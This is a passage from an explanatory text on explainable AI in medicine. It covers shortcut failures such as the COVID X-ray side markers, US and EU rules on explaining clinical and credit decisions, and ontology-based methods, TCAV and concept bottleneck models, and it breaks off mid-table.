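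Retellings often change the story. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, attributes the mistake to a black-box model. In the original account, readable rules revealed the pattern, which makes the case much better evidence for the value of domain terms. The rule would have passed an accuracy test on more records from the same hospitals, because the patients in them had received the same intensive care.

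The rule didn't mention intensive care, so doctors had to work out the cause from their own knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. A statement written entirely in clinical language can still describe only an association. Padmanabhan and colleagues similarly warn that when SHAP breaks down a prediction, a factor with a large contribution may be standing in for something nobody measured.

The doctors also had a firm opinion about asthma before they saw the rule. If intensive care had instead distorted the apparent effect of a blood test they had no opinion about, they could have read the resulting rule and seen nothing wrong with it.

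### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

During 2020, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated how such networks did this. They trained networks on the kind of data others had used, in which the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from one collection and those of other patients from another. Any difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label, whether or not it had anything to do with lungs. A shortcut is a pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the condition.

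The networks' c-statistic (0.5 is no better than chance) was above 0.99 on unseen X-rays from the same collections but dropped to about 0.7 on X-rays from other hospitals.

To find the reason, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, which often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays from one group to resemble those from the other, and it altered the markers too. Finally, they swapped the markers between images by hand, and the classifier's outputs shifted.

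Every radiologist knows what a side marker is and that it isn't a symptom. Once somebody could state the finding as "the output depends on the style of the side marker", the fault was obvious even without knowledge of neural networks, which supports the argument for domain terms. But the researchers found the fault with heat maps, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues class as quasi-explanations. As with the mast in the boat picture, people had to supply the concept, and here they supplied the right one.

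The marker's position, well away from the lungs, helped them. If the shortcut were something that affects the whole image, such as a difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines, the heat map might well highlight the lungs and falsely reassure a radiologist.

An explanation limited to signs of disease would have been worse than the heat map. It would have had no term for a side marker, just as a surrogate built from dermoscopic signs has no term for a ruler, so it would have attributed the network's output to some finding in the lungs. A vocabulary for checking a model therefore has to cover how people made and labelled the image as well as what is wrong with the patient.

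The first sign of trouble was the poor result at other hospitals, which testing revealed without explanation methods. That part of the case supports people who would rather test a model than explain it. The explanations helped afterwards by pointing to what was wrong with the training data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that researchers should examine such models with explanation methods before clinics use them. Zech and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that a network for detecting pneumonia relied on marks specific to each hospital, according to Padmanabhan and colleagues.

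### What medicine adds to high stakes

Aviation also has high stakes, yet it sometimes requires crews to follow a system without weighing its reasons, so high stakes can't be the whole reason medicine is the standard example. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues commands to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, one crew received a command to climb from the system while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and hit a cargo plane whose crew was descending on its own system's command. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules afterwards made it clearer that pilots must follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. Crews have only seconds to react, so their trust in the system has to come from testing done in advance.

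Doctors usually have more time. A dermatologist can check an explanation by looking at the mole again, ordering a biopsy or asking a colleague, so *c* in the example can be high.

Doctors are also personally responsible for their decisions. A doctor who removes a piece of skin on a program's advice usually remains answerable for the operation and may have to defend it to colleagues or a court. Citing a high activation in the model's last hidden layer would be a weak defence.

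Patients are also owed reasons. In many countries, doctors must tell a patient about a treatment's significant risks and the reasonable alternatives before the patient agrees to it. The UK Supreme Court set out such a duty in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015. A doctor can hardly discuss a model's recommendation with a patient without understanding it first. An explanation in medical terms helps the doctor understand it, but the doctor still has to put it in ordinary words, because a patient is unlikely to know what a blue-white veil is.

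Medicine makes the requirement unusually practical, too, because a hospital can start with the standard vocabularies that its records already use.

Finally, a model may move to a hospital with different patients and scanners, or the diseases and treatments at its current hospital may change. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a 2018 warning that an algorithm trained mostly on Western populations can perform poorly in underrepresented groups. A higher error rate strengthens the case for checking the model's answers. If the model in the example errs in 30% of cases at a new hospital instead of 10%, a doctor who catches half of the mistakes can wrongly override up to 21% of the right answers before checking does more harm than good. However, nobody knows the new error rate at first.

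The stakes are lower in lending than in medicine, but the law is more specific about reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender who refuses an applicant must be able to give the main specific reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulator's sample form lists reasons such as insufficient income or length of employment. This is close to a requirement to explain decisions in the field's own terms, but it is meant to serve rejected applicants, who may want to correct a mistake or suspect discrimination, rather than to help loan officers catch a model's errors.

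### The American rule is a condition for an exemption

In the United States, software that makes recommendations to clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. This condition is often described as a legal requirement. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current interpretation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issued this final guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

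A transcript by a regulatory consultancy, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace it.
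4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The melanoma model fails the first condition because the FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images, so it would remain a regulated device even if its output were perfectly explained in dermoscopic terms. The X-ray networks would fail for the same reason. The condition about review therefore doesn't change the regulatory status of the image-reading models that dominate the debate about heat maps.

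For software that can qualify, the fourth condition is fairly close to what Kovalerchuk and colleagues want. The FDA advises that the software base its recommendations on information that the intended professional could understand independently. It suggests showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It also asks for a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and for a warning when patient data are missing.

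The FDA is similarly cautious about unfamiliar inputs. In one of its examples, it says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test. It would oversee the program as a device if the program also used genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation.

None of this requires developers to use domain terms. The plain-language account may name machine-learning techniques, as long as the detail suits the reader. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth condition in some other way. They can also give up the exemption and submit their software for regulation as a device.

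The FDA does share the worry about doctors who can't check. It says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also says time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A program that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours is therefore a device, even if it uses the same inputs as the one that predicts long-term risk. So in emergencies, the FDA responds to the risk of serious errors by overseeing the software more closely, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to use a better explanation.

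Generative models in medical devices may get their own rules. On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use these models and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports assessing a device's risk, and therefore how much scrutiny it needs, by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

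### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring or triaging emergency patients. Others, usually including AI in medical devices, are high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of one. Three articles of the Act concern explanation.

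| Article | Who it is for | What they must get |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Output it can interpret, with comprehensible instructions |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system | The means to interpret the output correctly and override it |
| 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would normally apply to a melanoma model sold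 as a medical device.

Its duties could also shrink before then. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for some regulated products if the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems are affected and what the limits are.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", but only for the uses listed in Annex III. Someone refused a loan because of a credit-scoring system could use this right. A patient wrongly diagnosed by a melanoma model usually couldn't. A patient given low priority by a triage system might be able to.

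It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Two law firm notes suggest that Article 86 itself was not postponed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties the postponement to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) says that dates the amendments don't specifically address stay as they were. On that reading, the right has existed since 2 August 2026.

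None of the three articles requires domain terms. Articles 13 and 14 require output that its users can interpret, and a hospital could try to meet that requirement with training or a well-documented heat map. According to the official commentary to Article 86, reproduced on the legal website Springlex, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This means the explanation must be useful, but it doesn't specify the vocabulary. Technical standards may eventually be more specific, and they will matter a great deal because, under the Act, a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

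The clearest ruling against explanations in unfamiliar terms comes from data-protection law. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached that result, and the dispute went to the EU Court of Justice as case C-203/22. On 27 February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

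An answer such as "with €300 more monthly income you would have passed" needs no terms from outside the field. However, the Court did not require the vocabulary of credit experts. It required an explanation that the affected person can understand, and a risk analyst's jargon could be as hard for that person to follow as a formula.

The ruling also applies to little of medicine, because it interprets a right that covers automated decisions, and a doctor who weighs a model's output against other evidence is making a human decision. In an earlier credit case, however, decided in December 2023, the Court treated a score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same argument might apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a model's score.

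## Explaining a finished model through a written ontology

To explain a model in a field's own terms, a developer can start from an ontology that experts have already written. In this kind of post hoc explanation, a separate program runs the finished model on many cases and looks for a way to describe the model's answers using the ontology's concepts.

### Growing a tree by questioning the network

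*Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2021) describes a program of this kind called Trepan Reloaded. It extends Trepan, a 1995 algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. A decision tree is a set of questions about a case, such as whether an applicant's income is low. The answer to each question determines either the next question or the final decision.

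Trepan grows its tree as follows:

1. It runs the network on the training cases and records the outputs.
2. It picks the branch with the most room for improvement.
3. It makes up extra cases that would reach that branch and runs the network on them too.
4. It tries the possible questions and keeps the one that best separates the network's different answers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until each branch holds almost only one answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

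A decision tree trained on data alone has fewer cases to learn from with each split. Trepan avoids this problem because it can always query the network again.

To compare questions, Trepan uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If the network gives answer *c* to a share *p*(*c*) of the cases in group *S*, then

H(S) = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c).

With two possible answers, the entropy is 0 if all the cases have the same answer and 1 if they are split equally between the two. The information gain (IG) of a question is the entropy before the question is asked minus the average entropy of the groups it creates, weighted by their size.

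Here is an invented lender whose network refuses everyone with a poor credit record and nobody else:

| Applicants | Good record (approved) | Poor record (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 765 | 35 |
| Low income | 35 | 165 |

The entropy of the 1,000 applicants is 0.72. A question about credit records sorts them perfectly, so its gain is the full 0.72. A question about income leaves both groups mixed, so its gain is only 0.38. Trepan would therefore use the credit question and stop, giving a correct explanation of the network.

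Trepan Reloaded adjusts these gains. Confalonieri and colleagues assume that people understand general concepts more easily than specific ones, and they measure how specific a concept is by its information content (IC):

IC(X) = 1 − log|subConcepts(X)| / log|sub(T)|.

Here |subConcepts(X)| is the number of concepts at or below X in the ontology T, and |sub(T)| is the number of concepts in the whole ontology. The paper's example is a small loan ontology with 13 concepts, including a few that exist only for logical reasons, such as "nothing", which lies below every other concept. Entity has 12 concepts at or below it, which gives an information content of 0.03 (the paper prints 0.04). LoanApplicant has only itself and "nothing", which gives 0.73. By the same formula, Gender has four (itself, Male, Female and "nothing"), which gives 0.46.

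The program then replaces each gain with

IG′ = (1 − IC) × IG.

Gender keeps 54% of its gain, while a concept as specific as LoanApplicant keeps 27%. A feature that specific must therefore separate the network's answers twice as well as gender to be chosen ahead of it. Gender did become the first question in the study's small loan tree, and Confalonieri and colleagues attribute this to gender being more abstract in the ontology than marital status or self-employment.

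This side effect is worrying because people tend to assume that the question at the top of a tree matters most to the model, and a regulator who saw gender there would suspect discrimination. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest using such trees to look for this kind of bias. But gender's position depends partly on how much detail the ontology's author included. If the author added education to the 13 concepts, with five levels below it, education would keep 66% of its gain, and the share that gender keeps would fall to 47%. The tree could then start with education, even though the network had not changed.

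### What volunteers could do with the trees

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees on 63 volunteers. They trained one network on heart-disease records and another on loan applications, and wrote a small ontology for each field. They then extracted small, medium and large trees from each network with both versions of Trepan, twelve trees in all. Each volunteer saw trees from only one field and didn't know which version had produced them.

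| Task | Correct with Trepan | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case using the tree | 87% | 94% | 43 s → 24 s |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 s → 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s → 58 s |

The volunteers also felt more confident with the new trees and rated them easier to understand. The new trees were slightly simpler in structure, but their advantage remained after the researchers allowed for that. In the last task, the improvement in correct answers was clear only for loans.

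Agreement with the network fell only slightly, from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease and from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans. A rough calculation suggests that this loss was worth accepting. If the volunteers' overall accuracy in the first task applies to the heart trees, and their reading mistakes are independent of the trees' own mistakes, a person would predict the network's output correctly 79% of the time with the ordinary tree and 84% with the new one.

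However, the 63 volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Of these, 28 had a doctorate and 47 already knew something about decision trees, but that background doesn't make them clinicians. The assumption that general concepts are easier may not hold for experts. A cardiologist could well prefer a question about a particular kind of chest pain to one about chest pain in general.

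The heart tree is also much less accurate than the network it explains. The network diagnosed 94.65% of the test patients correctly, while the new tree diagnosed 82.80% correctly. The tree therefore leaves out some of what makes the network accurate, and even a doctor who understood the tree perfectly could not learn that part from it.

### The missing credit history

Trepan Reloaded can only use features that appear in the ontology. *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, states that the program sets the gain of any missing feature to zero. The loan data included each applicant's credit history and education, but the ontology had no concept for either. The loan tree therefore couldn't include credit history, even if the network relied on it alone.

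In the invented example, the gain from the credit question would drop from 0.72 to zero, so the program would use the income question instead. The resulting tree approves people with high incomes and refuses the rest. It agrees with the network on 765 approvals and 165 refusals, so its fidelity is 93%, about the same as in the real study. But it is completely wrong about how the network decides. According to the tree, the 165 applicants with low incomes and poor records need to earn more, but if they did, the network would refuse them again.

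The volunteers' results can't reveal this kind of failure, because an answer to "what could this applicant do to get the loan?" counted as correct if it agreed with the tree.

Fidelity does reveal an omission if nothing in the ontology can substitute for the missing feature. If income were unrelated to credit records, a question about income would be useless and the best tree would approve everyone. Its fidelity would drop to 80%, because the lender approves four applicants in five. That figure can look respectable on its own, so fidelity needs to be compared with that of the simplest possible guess.

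In the real loan study, fidelity fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A drop this small could mean either that the network made little use of credit history or that it used credit history heavily but other features carried much the same information. A melanoma network that responds to rulers poses the same problem, except that here the gap was in an ontology that researchers had written for the purpose.

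A developer can check this with little effort by also growing an ordinary Trepan tree and seeing which of its features the ontology lacks. A better check is to change an applicant's credit record, leave everything else alone and run the network again.

An ontology can also guide an explanation without filtering out the words it doesn't cover. *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2020) explains text classifiers by leaving out words and recording how the output changes. If the ontology connects two words, such as "smoke" and "addiction" in a message about drugs, the program leaves them out together. It still tests all the other words individually. Lai and colleagues chose this design because most ontologies cover only a limited number of core concepts, since rich ones are expensive to build.

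### Artificial patients built from disease codes

Medical records are more complicated than loan applications because a patient's history is a series of visits, each with its own list of diagnoses. In *Doctor XAI*, Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi (2020) explain a network called Doctor AI, which learned from the records of 260,000 patients to predict the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. They use ICD-9, an older revision of the International Classification of Diseases, to decide which patients are alike.

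Doctor XAI produces a local explanation in the form of a rule. To find the rule, the program needs to know how the network responds to many similar patients. It measures the similarity of two disease codes *a* and *b* by their positions in the ICD-9 hierarchy:

similarity = 2 × d(L, R) / (d(a, L) + d(b, L) + 2 × d(L, R)).

R is the top of the hierarchy, L is the lowest category that contains both codes, and d is the number of steps between two points. Wrist fracture and hand fracture are each one step below "fracture of upper limb", which is two steps from the top, so their similarity is 4 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.67. Wrist fracture and bacterial food poisoning share only the top of the hierarchy, so their similarity is 0. Without the hierarchy, a program would treat all three codes as equally different.

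The program measures the distance between two visits by the changes needed to turn one list of codes into the other. Inserting or deleting a code adds 1 to the distance, and replacing a code adds 1 minus the similarity between the two codes, so replacing a broken wrist with a broken hand adds only 0.33. The rest of the procedure resembles Trepan's. The program finds the real patients closest to the original patient and creates artificial patients by hiding groups of related codes in their histories. It runs Doctor AI on the artificial patients, fits a decision tree to the outputs, and reads off the conditions along the original patient's branch.

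Panigutti and colleagues alter the neighbours' histories instead of the patient's own because small changes to one history might never change the network's output, and a decision tree can't learn anything from cases that all have the same output.

The method did better with the ICD-9 hierarchy than without it on every measure in the evaluation. Confalonieri and colleagues point out that the evaluation measured how complex the rules were but did not directly test whether people understood them.

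Doctor XAI largely avoids the credit-history problem, because the diagnoses that Doctor AI receives are already ICD-9 codes. But comparing patients by the ICD-9 hierarchy can give misleading results, because ICD-9 was designed for recording diseases and can place two diseases far apart even when they are closely related in a patient. For example, it puts viral hepatitis under infections and cirrhosis under digestive diseases, so the formula gives them a similarity of 0, although chronic hepatitis can cause cirrhosis.

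Newer systems add a language model. *NEURON* (2026) describes one in which the language model receives SHAP's breakdown of a prediction, the patient's clinical notes, and information from the structure of SNOMED CT, and writes the explanation in prose. This should read more naturally than a rule from a decision tree, but the added step can also introduce differences between the explanation and what the predictive model computed.

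### Describing the difference between two groups

Concept induction searches the ontology for a description directly, without a tree. The program takes a group of positive examples P, a group of negative examples N and an ontology K written in a description logic, a formal language designed for ontologies. It looks for an expression that K implies for every example in P but does not imply for any example in N. If no expression fits perfectly, it returns the closest ones, each with a score.

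A developer could use this to study a classifier's mistakes. P might be the pictures it wrongly labelled as kitchens, and N the pictures it correctly rejected. An answer such as "contains a microwave oven" would suggest that the classifier mistakes offices with microwaves for kitchens.

The search is slow because exact methods must run a logical reasoning program several times for each candidate expression. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, therefore used ECII, a faster program that uses only a plain hierarchy of concepts. They built their hierarchy from Wikipedia's categories. After they broke the loops in which a category contained itself several levels down, the hierarchy had about 1.86 million concepts.

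In their first experiment, people looked at two groups of eight photographs, such as bedrooms and parks, and chose the better of two lists of words describing the difference. The experiment tested only the descriptions, so it used no real classifier. People preferred lists written by humans to ECII's lists 87% of the time. They preferred ECII's lists to lists it had produced after the researchers shuffled the photographs between the groups, also 87% of the time. But the quality of ECII's lists varied widely. For valleys and yards, people preferred the list from the shuffled photographs by 74 votes to 24.

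The second experiment used a real classifier's mistakes. Participants read a list and chose which of two groups of pictures it described. They did better than chance with ECII's lists and better still with lists written by people, although the researchers had removed ECII's most abstract terms.

These results suggest that familiar words alone don't make a good explanation. Few terms in Wikipedia's categories would be unfamiliar to an ordinary reader, yet people usually thought ECII's choice of them was worse than a human's. A program also has to pick the words that a person would consider relevant, and a domain ontology doesn't necessarily record which those are.

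*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) also applies concept induction to the inside of a network. It looks for a label for each unit of a hidden layer and then checks that label. The positive examples are pictures that activate the unit strongly, and the negative examples are ones that barely activate it. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) gives two of the resulting labels, "building" for one unit and "footboard, chain" for another. The second label has the same flaw as the sum of blood pressure and temperature.

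*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) notes two limits of this earlier work, which relied on lists of the objects in whole images and examined only the last dense layer of the network. The new study instead uses measurements of smaller patches and examines three depths of networks that classify farm images.

### Explanations as database queries

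A description that picks out certain cases is very close to a database query. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* uses this similarity. Its example is a program that classifies recordings of coughs by whether the patient should seek medical advice. Doctors can't interpret the sound wave, so medical professionals first describe each recording in standard terms.

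| Patient | Findings | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sore throat | no advice needed |
| 2 | shortness of breath | no advice needed |
| 3 | sore throat, shortness of breath | seek advice |
| 4 | sore throat, dry cough | seek advice |
| 5 | sore throat, loose cough | seek advice |

SNOMED CT links the terms by classing dry and loose coughs as coughs, and coughs and shortness of breath as lung findings. The explainer then searches for a query that returns only patients 3, 4 and 5. It scores each query by precision (the share of returned patients whom the program sends for advice) and recall (the share of patients sent for advice whom the query returns).

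| Query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| sore throat and a lung finding | 100% | 100% |
| cough | 100% | 67% |
| sore throat | 75% | 100% |
| shortness of breath | 50% | 33% |

No patient's description includes the words "lung finding". The explainer could use the concept only by deducing it from SNOMED CT. Without the concept, the rule would have had to list three separate findings.

The perfect scores don't prove that the program recognises sore throats. It receives only sound, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can know whether it uses anything like these concepts. If all the recordings of patients with sore throats were also short, the explainer couldn't tell which of the two the program was responding to. More detailed descriptions also make it more likely that some query fits perfectly by coincidence, as the paper warns, and with only five patients such a coincidence is very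 likely.

A better test used CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-drawn pictures of simple solids with a deliberate bias. Pictures in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in that class's training and validation pictures, but not always in its test pictures. A network trained on the collection correctly classified 99.4% of the validation pictures, but only 118 of the 750 test pictures in the first class. Working with the test pictures, the explainer exposed the colour bias by finding a rule without exceptions: if a picture has a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, the network puts it in the first class.

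This worked partly because the vocabulary included colours and the test pictures contained large cubes that weren't grey. On the first class's training pictures, "large cube" and "large grey cube" would have fitted equally well. The cases a developer uses for an explanation therefore matter as much as the ontology. The lender in the earlier example, for instance, would need plenty of applicants with high incomes and poor credit records.

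In *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*, Papi, Cima and colleagues replace the experts' descriptions with a mapping, a set of rules that translate raw data into concepts. Each explanation is logically guaranteed to be true of the case in question and to cover only cases to which the classifier gives the same answer.

Their example is a classifier that recommends a film if the average of its public and critics' ratings is at least 5 and it has no famous actors. Under the mapping and the ontology, a film rated 10 by either the public or the critics is a cult movie, and a low-budget film without famous actors is a B-movie. If a low-budget film has no famous actors and both ratings are 10, the best explanation for recommending it is that it is a cult movie and a B-movie.

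The guarantee holds, because a single 10 is enough to bring the average to 5 and a B-movie has no stars. But the classifier doesn't use the budget, which is part of the definition of a B-movie, so a producer who cut a film's budget because of the explanation would gain nothing. The classifier would also recommend a film with two ratings of 6 and no stars, which isn't a cult movie. The explanation gives a condition that guarantees the recommendation, but the classifier applies a different one.

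The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. Papi and colleagues prove that checking a proposed explanation is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large problems. Papi, in *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, adds that the results so far cover only inputs with a finite number of possible values, so a continuous measurement such as creatinine would first have to be divided into ranges.

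### Building the ontology from experiments on the model

A concept can accompany a model's answers without influencing them, as the film's budget does. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) tests for influence by removing things from a picture. It then builds an ontology from the results rather than starting with one.

OCCAM needs only the classifier's outputs. For each picture, a language model that can process images proposes concepts, such as "beak" or "feathers". A second program outlines each concept in the picture, and OCCAM discards any concept the program can't find. A third program erases one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background. OCCAM runs the classifier on the edited picture and records how far the classifier's confidence in the original answer falls. It stores these measurements in a graph that links pictures, concepts and classes, so a user can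 ask which concepts matter most for a whole class.

On one standard network, removing a concept lowered the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most influential concept in each picture lowered it by 94%. With an earlier method that needs access to the network's internals, the drops were 44% and 84%.

Some of these large effects are trivial. In OCCAM's macaw example, erasing "parrot" or "macaw" had a far larger effect than erasing "beak" or "eye". But erasing the macaw removes the whole bird, so a large effect is unsurprising. Russo and colleagues do correct for the size of the erased area when they compare classifiers that link pictures with text.

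That comparison also showed that hair influenced how all the classifiers identified pictures of volleyball, and that two of them were sensitive to smiling faces. Nobody writing an ontology of volleyball would think to include smiles. OCCAM can report them because its vocabulary comes from what is in the picture, so in principle it could also report a ruler beside a mole or a letter on an X-ray.

However, the method can erase only things that have an outline, so it would miss a difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners. It would also work poorly on a network that recognises melanoma from either of two signs. Erasing either sign would leave the other, so the network's confidence would hardly change and both signs would look unimportant.

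The evidence so far comes from everyday photographs. Thirty people recruited online rated how well reports on five classes fitted the pictures. Reports written using the ontology scored 4.70 out of 5, slightly higher than the 4.55 for reports written from a plain summary of the same measurements. The raters were not experts in any relevant field, and Russo and colleagues say the ratings are not a formal user study.

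OCCAM's ontology also differs from SNOMED CT and DEVO. It records how a classifier's output changes when something is removed from an image, not what a blue-white veil is or why it suggests melanoma. A dermatologist would have to supply that knowledge, but could probably see quickly that "ruler" shouldn't be near the top of the list.

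## Testing for clinical concepts in a neural network, and building them in

Most of the ontology methods need only a model's outputs. A developer who also has access to the hidden layers can check them for a particular clinical concept, such as an atypical pigment network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

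### A direction for each concept

TCAV has four steps:

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, and a second set of random pictures.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one hidden layer.
3. It finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side, is the concept activation vector.
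4. It takes each picture of a class, such as melanoma, and works out whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the network's score for the class.

Let *h* be the melanoma score before its conversion to a probability, *a* the layer's activations for one photograph, and *v* the concept's direction, scaled to a length of 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is then

S = ∇h(a) · v.

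The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises as each activation rises. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma photographs for which S is positive.

Here is an invented layer with only two units, in which the direction for "atypical pigment network" is (0.8, 0.6):

| Melanoma photograph | Gradient for unit 1 | Gradient for unit 2 | S |
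|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.22 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.06 |

For photograph A, S is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. B and E count equally, although the concept has eight times as much effect on B.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, will produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

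The user needs examples of the concept and access to the network's internals, but doesn't have to retrain the network. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough for one of the concepts tested.

Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with some of the captions wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people shown heat maps instead could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

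### Dermoscopic signs in a skin-lesion network

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) tried TCAV on dermatologists' concepts in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*. Their model distinguishes melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. One of their two sets of annotated photographs had 216 lesions with an atypical pigment network and 335 with a typical one. An atypical pigment network pushed the model's output towards melanoma and away from nevus, and a typical one did the reverse. Irregular streaks and blue-white veils also pushed the output towards melanoma, as expected from the textbooks.

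The evidence does not fully support Lucieri and colleagues' conclusion that the neural network uses disease-related concepts much as dermatologists do. Atypical pigment networks are more common in melanomas, so the direction that separates lesions with this sign from lesions without it may partly separate melanomas from moles. Moving along it would then raise the melanoma score even if the neural network ignored pigment networks. A stricter test would take both sets of examples from melanomas alone, but that needs more annotated photographs. The study's second collection had only 200 photographs, and many of the concepts were barely detectable in it.

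The dermoscopic signs were also the only concepts on the list. TCAV would work just as well with photographs of rulers, but someone would first have to suspect that the network was responding to them. Sparse autoencoders instead extract features from the network, which people then try to name. *Integrating domain knowledge for enhanced concept model explainability in Plant Disease classification*, by Amara, Samuel and König-Ries, takes its concepts from an ontology of tomato diseases. The ontology links bacterial spot to brown coloration, for instance, and a program then generates pictures in shades of brown to represent that concept. Users don't have to choose the concepts themselves, but an ontology of symptoms would also leave out rulers, because they aren't symptoms.

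TCAV can show a doctor which concepts a network relies on, but it gives her no way to change how much weight they get. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the TCAV scores were high for a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often graded mild cases too high. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight.

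### Making the answer depend on named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a design that does let a doctor intervene. It splits the model into two functions:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ).

The first function, g, turns the image x into a list of concept values ĉ. The second, f, computes the answer ŷ from those values alone. Usually g is a deep network and f is a much smaller model, such as a weighted sum.

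Suppose a bottleneck model examines the mole on the patient's back and again outputs 0.83. The weights here are invented.

| Concept | Value from g | Weight in f | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
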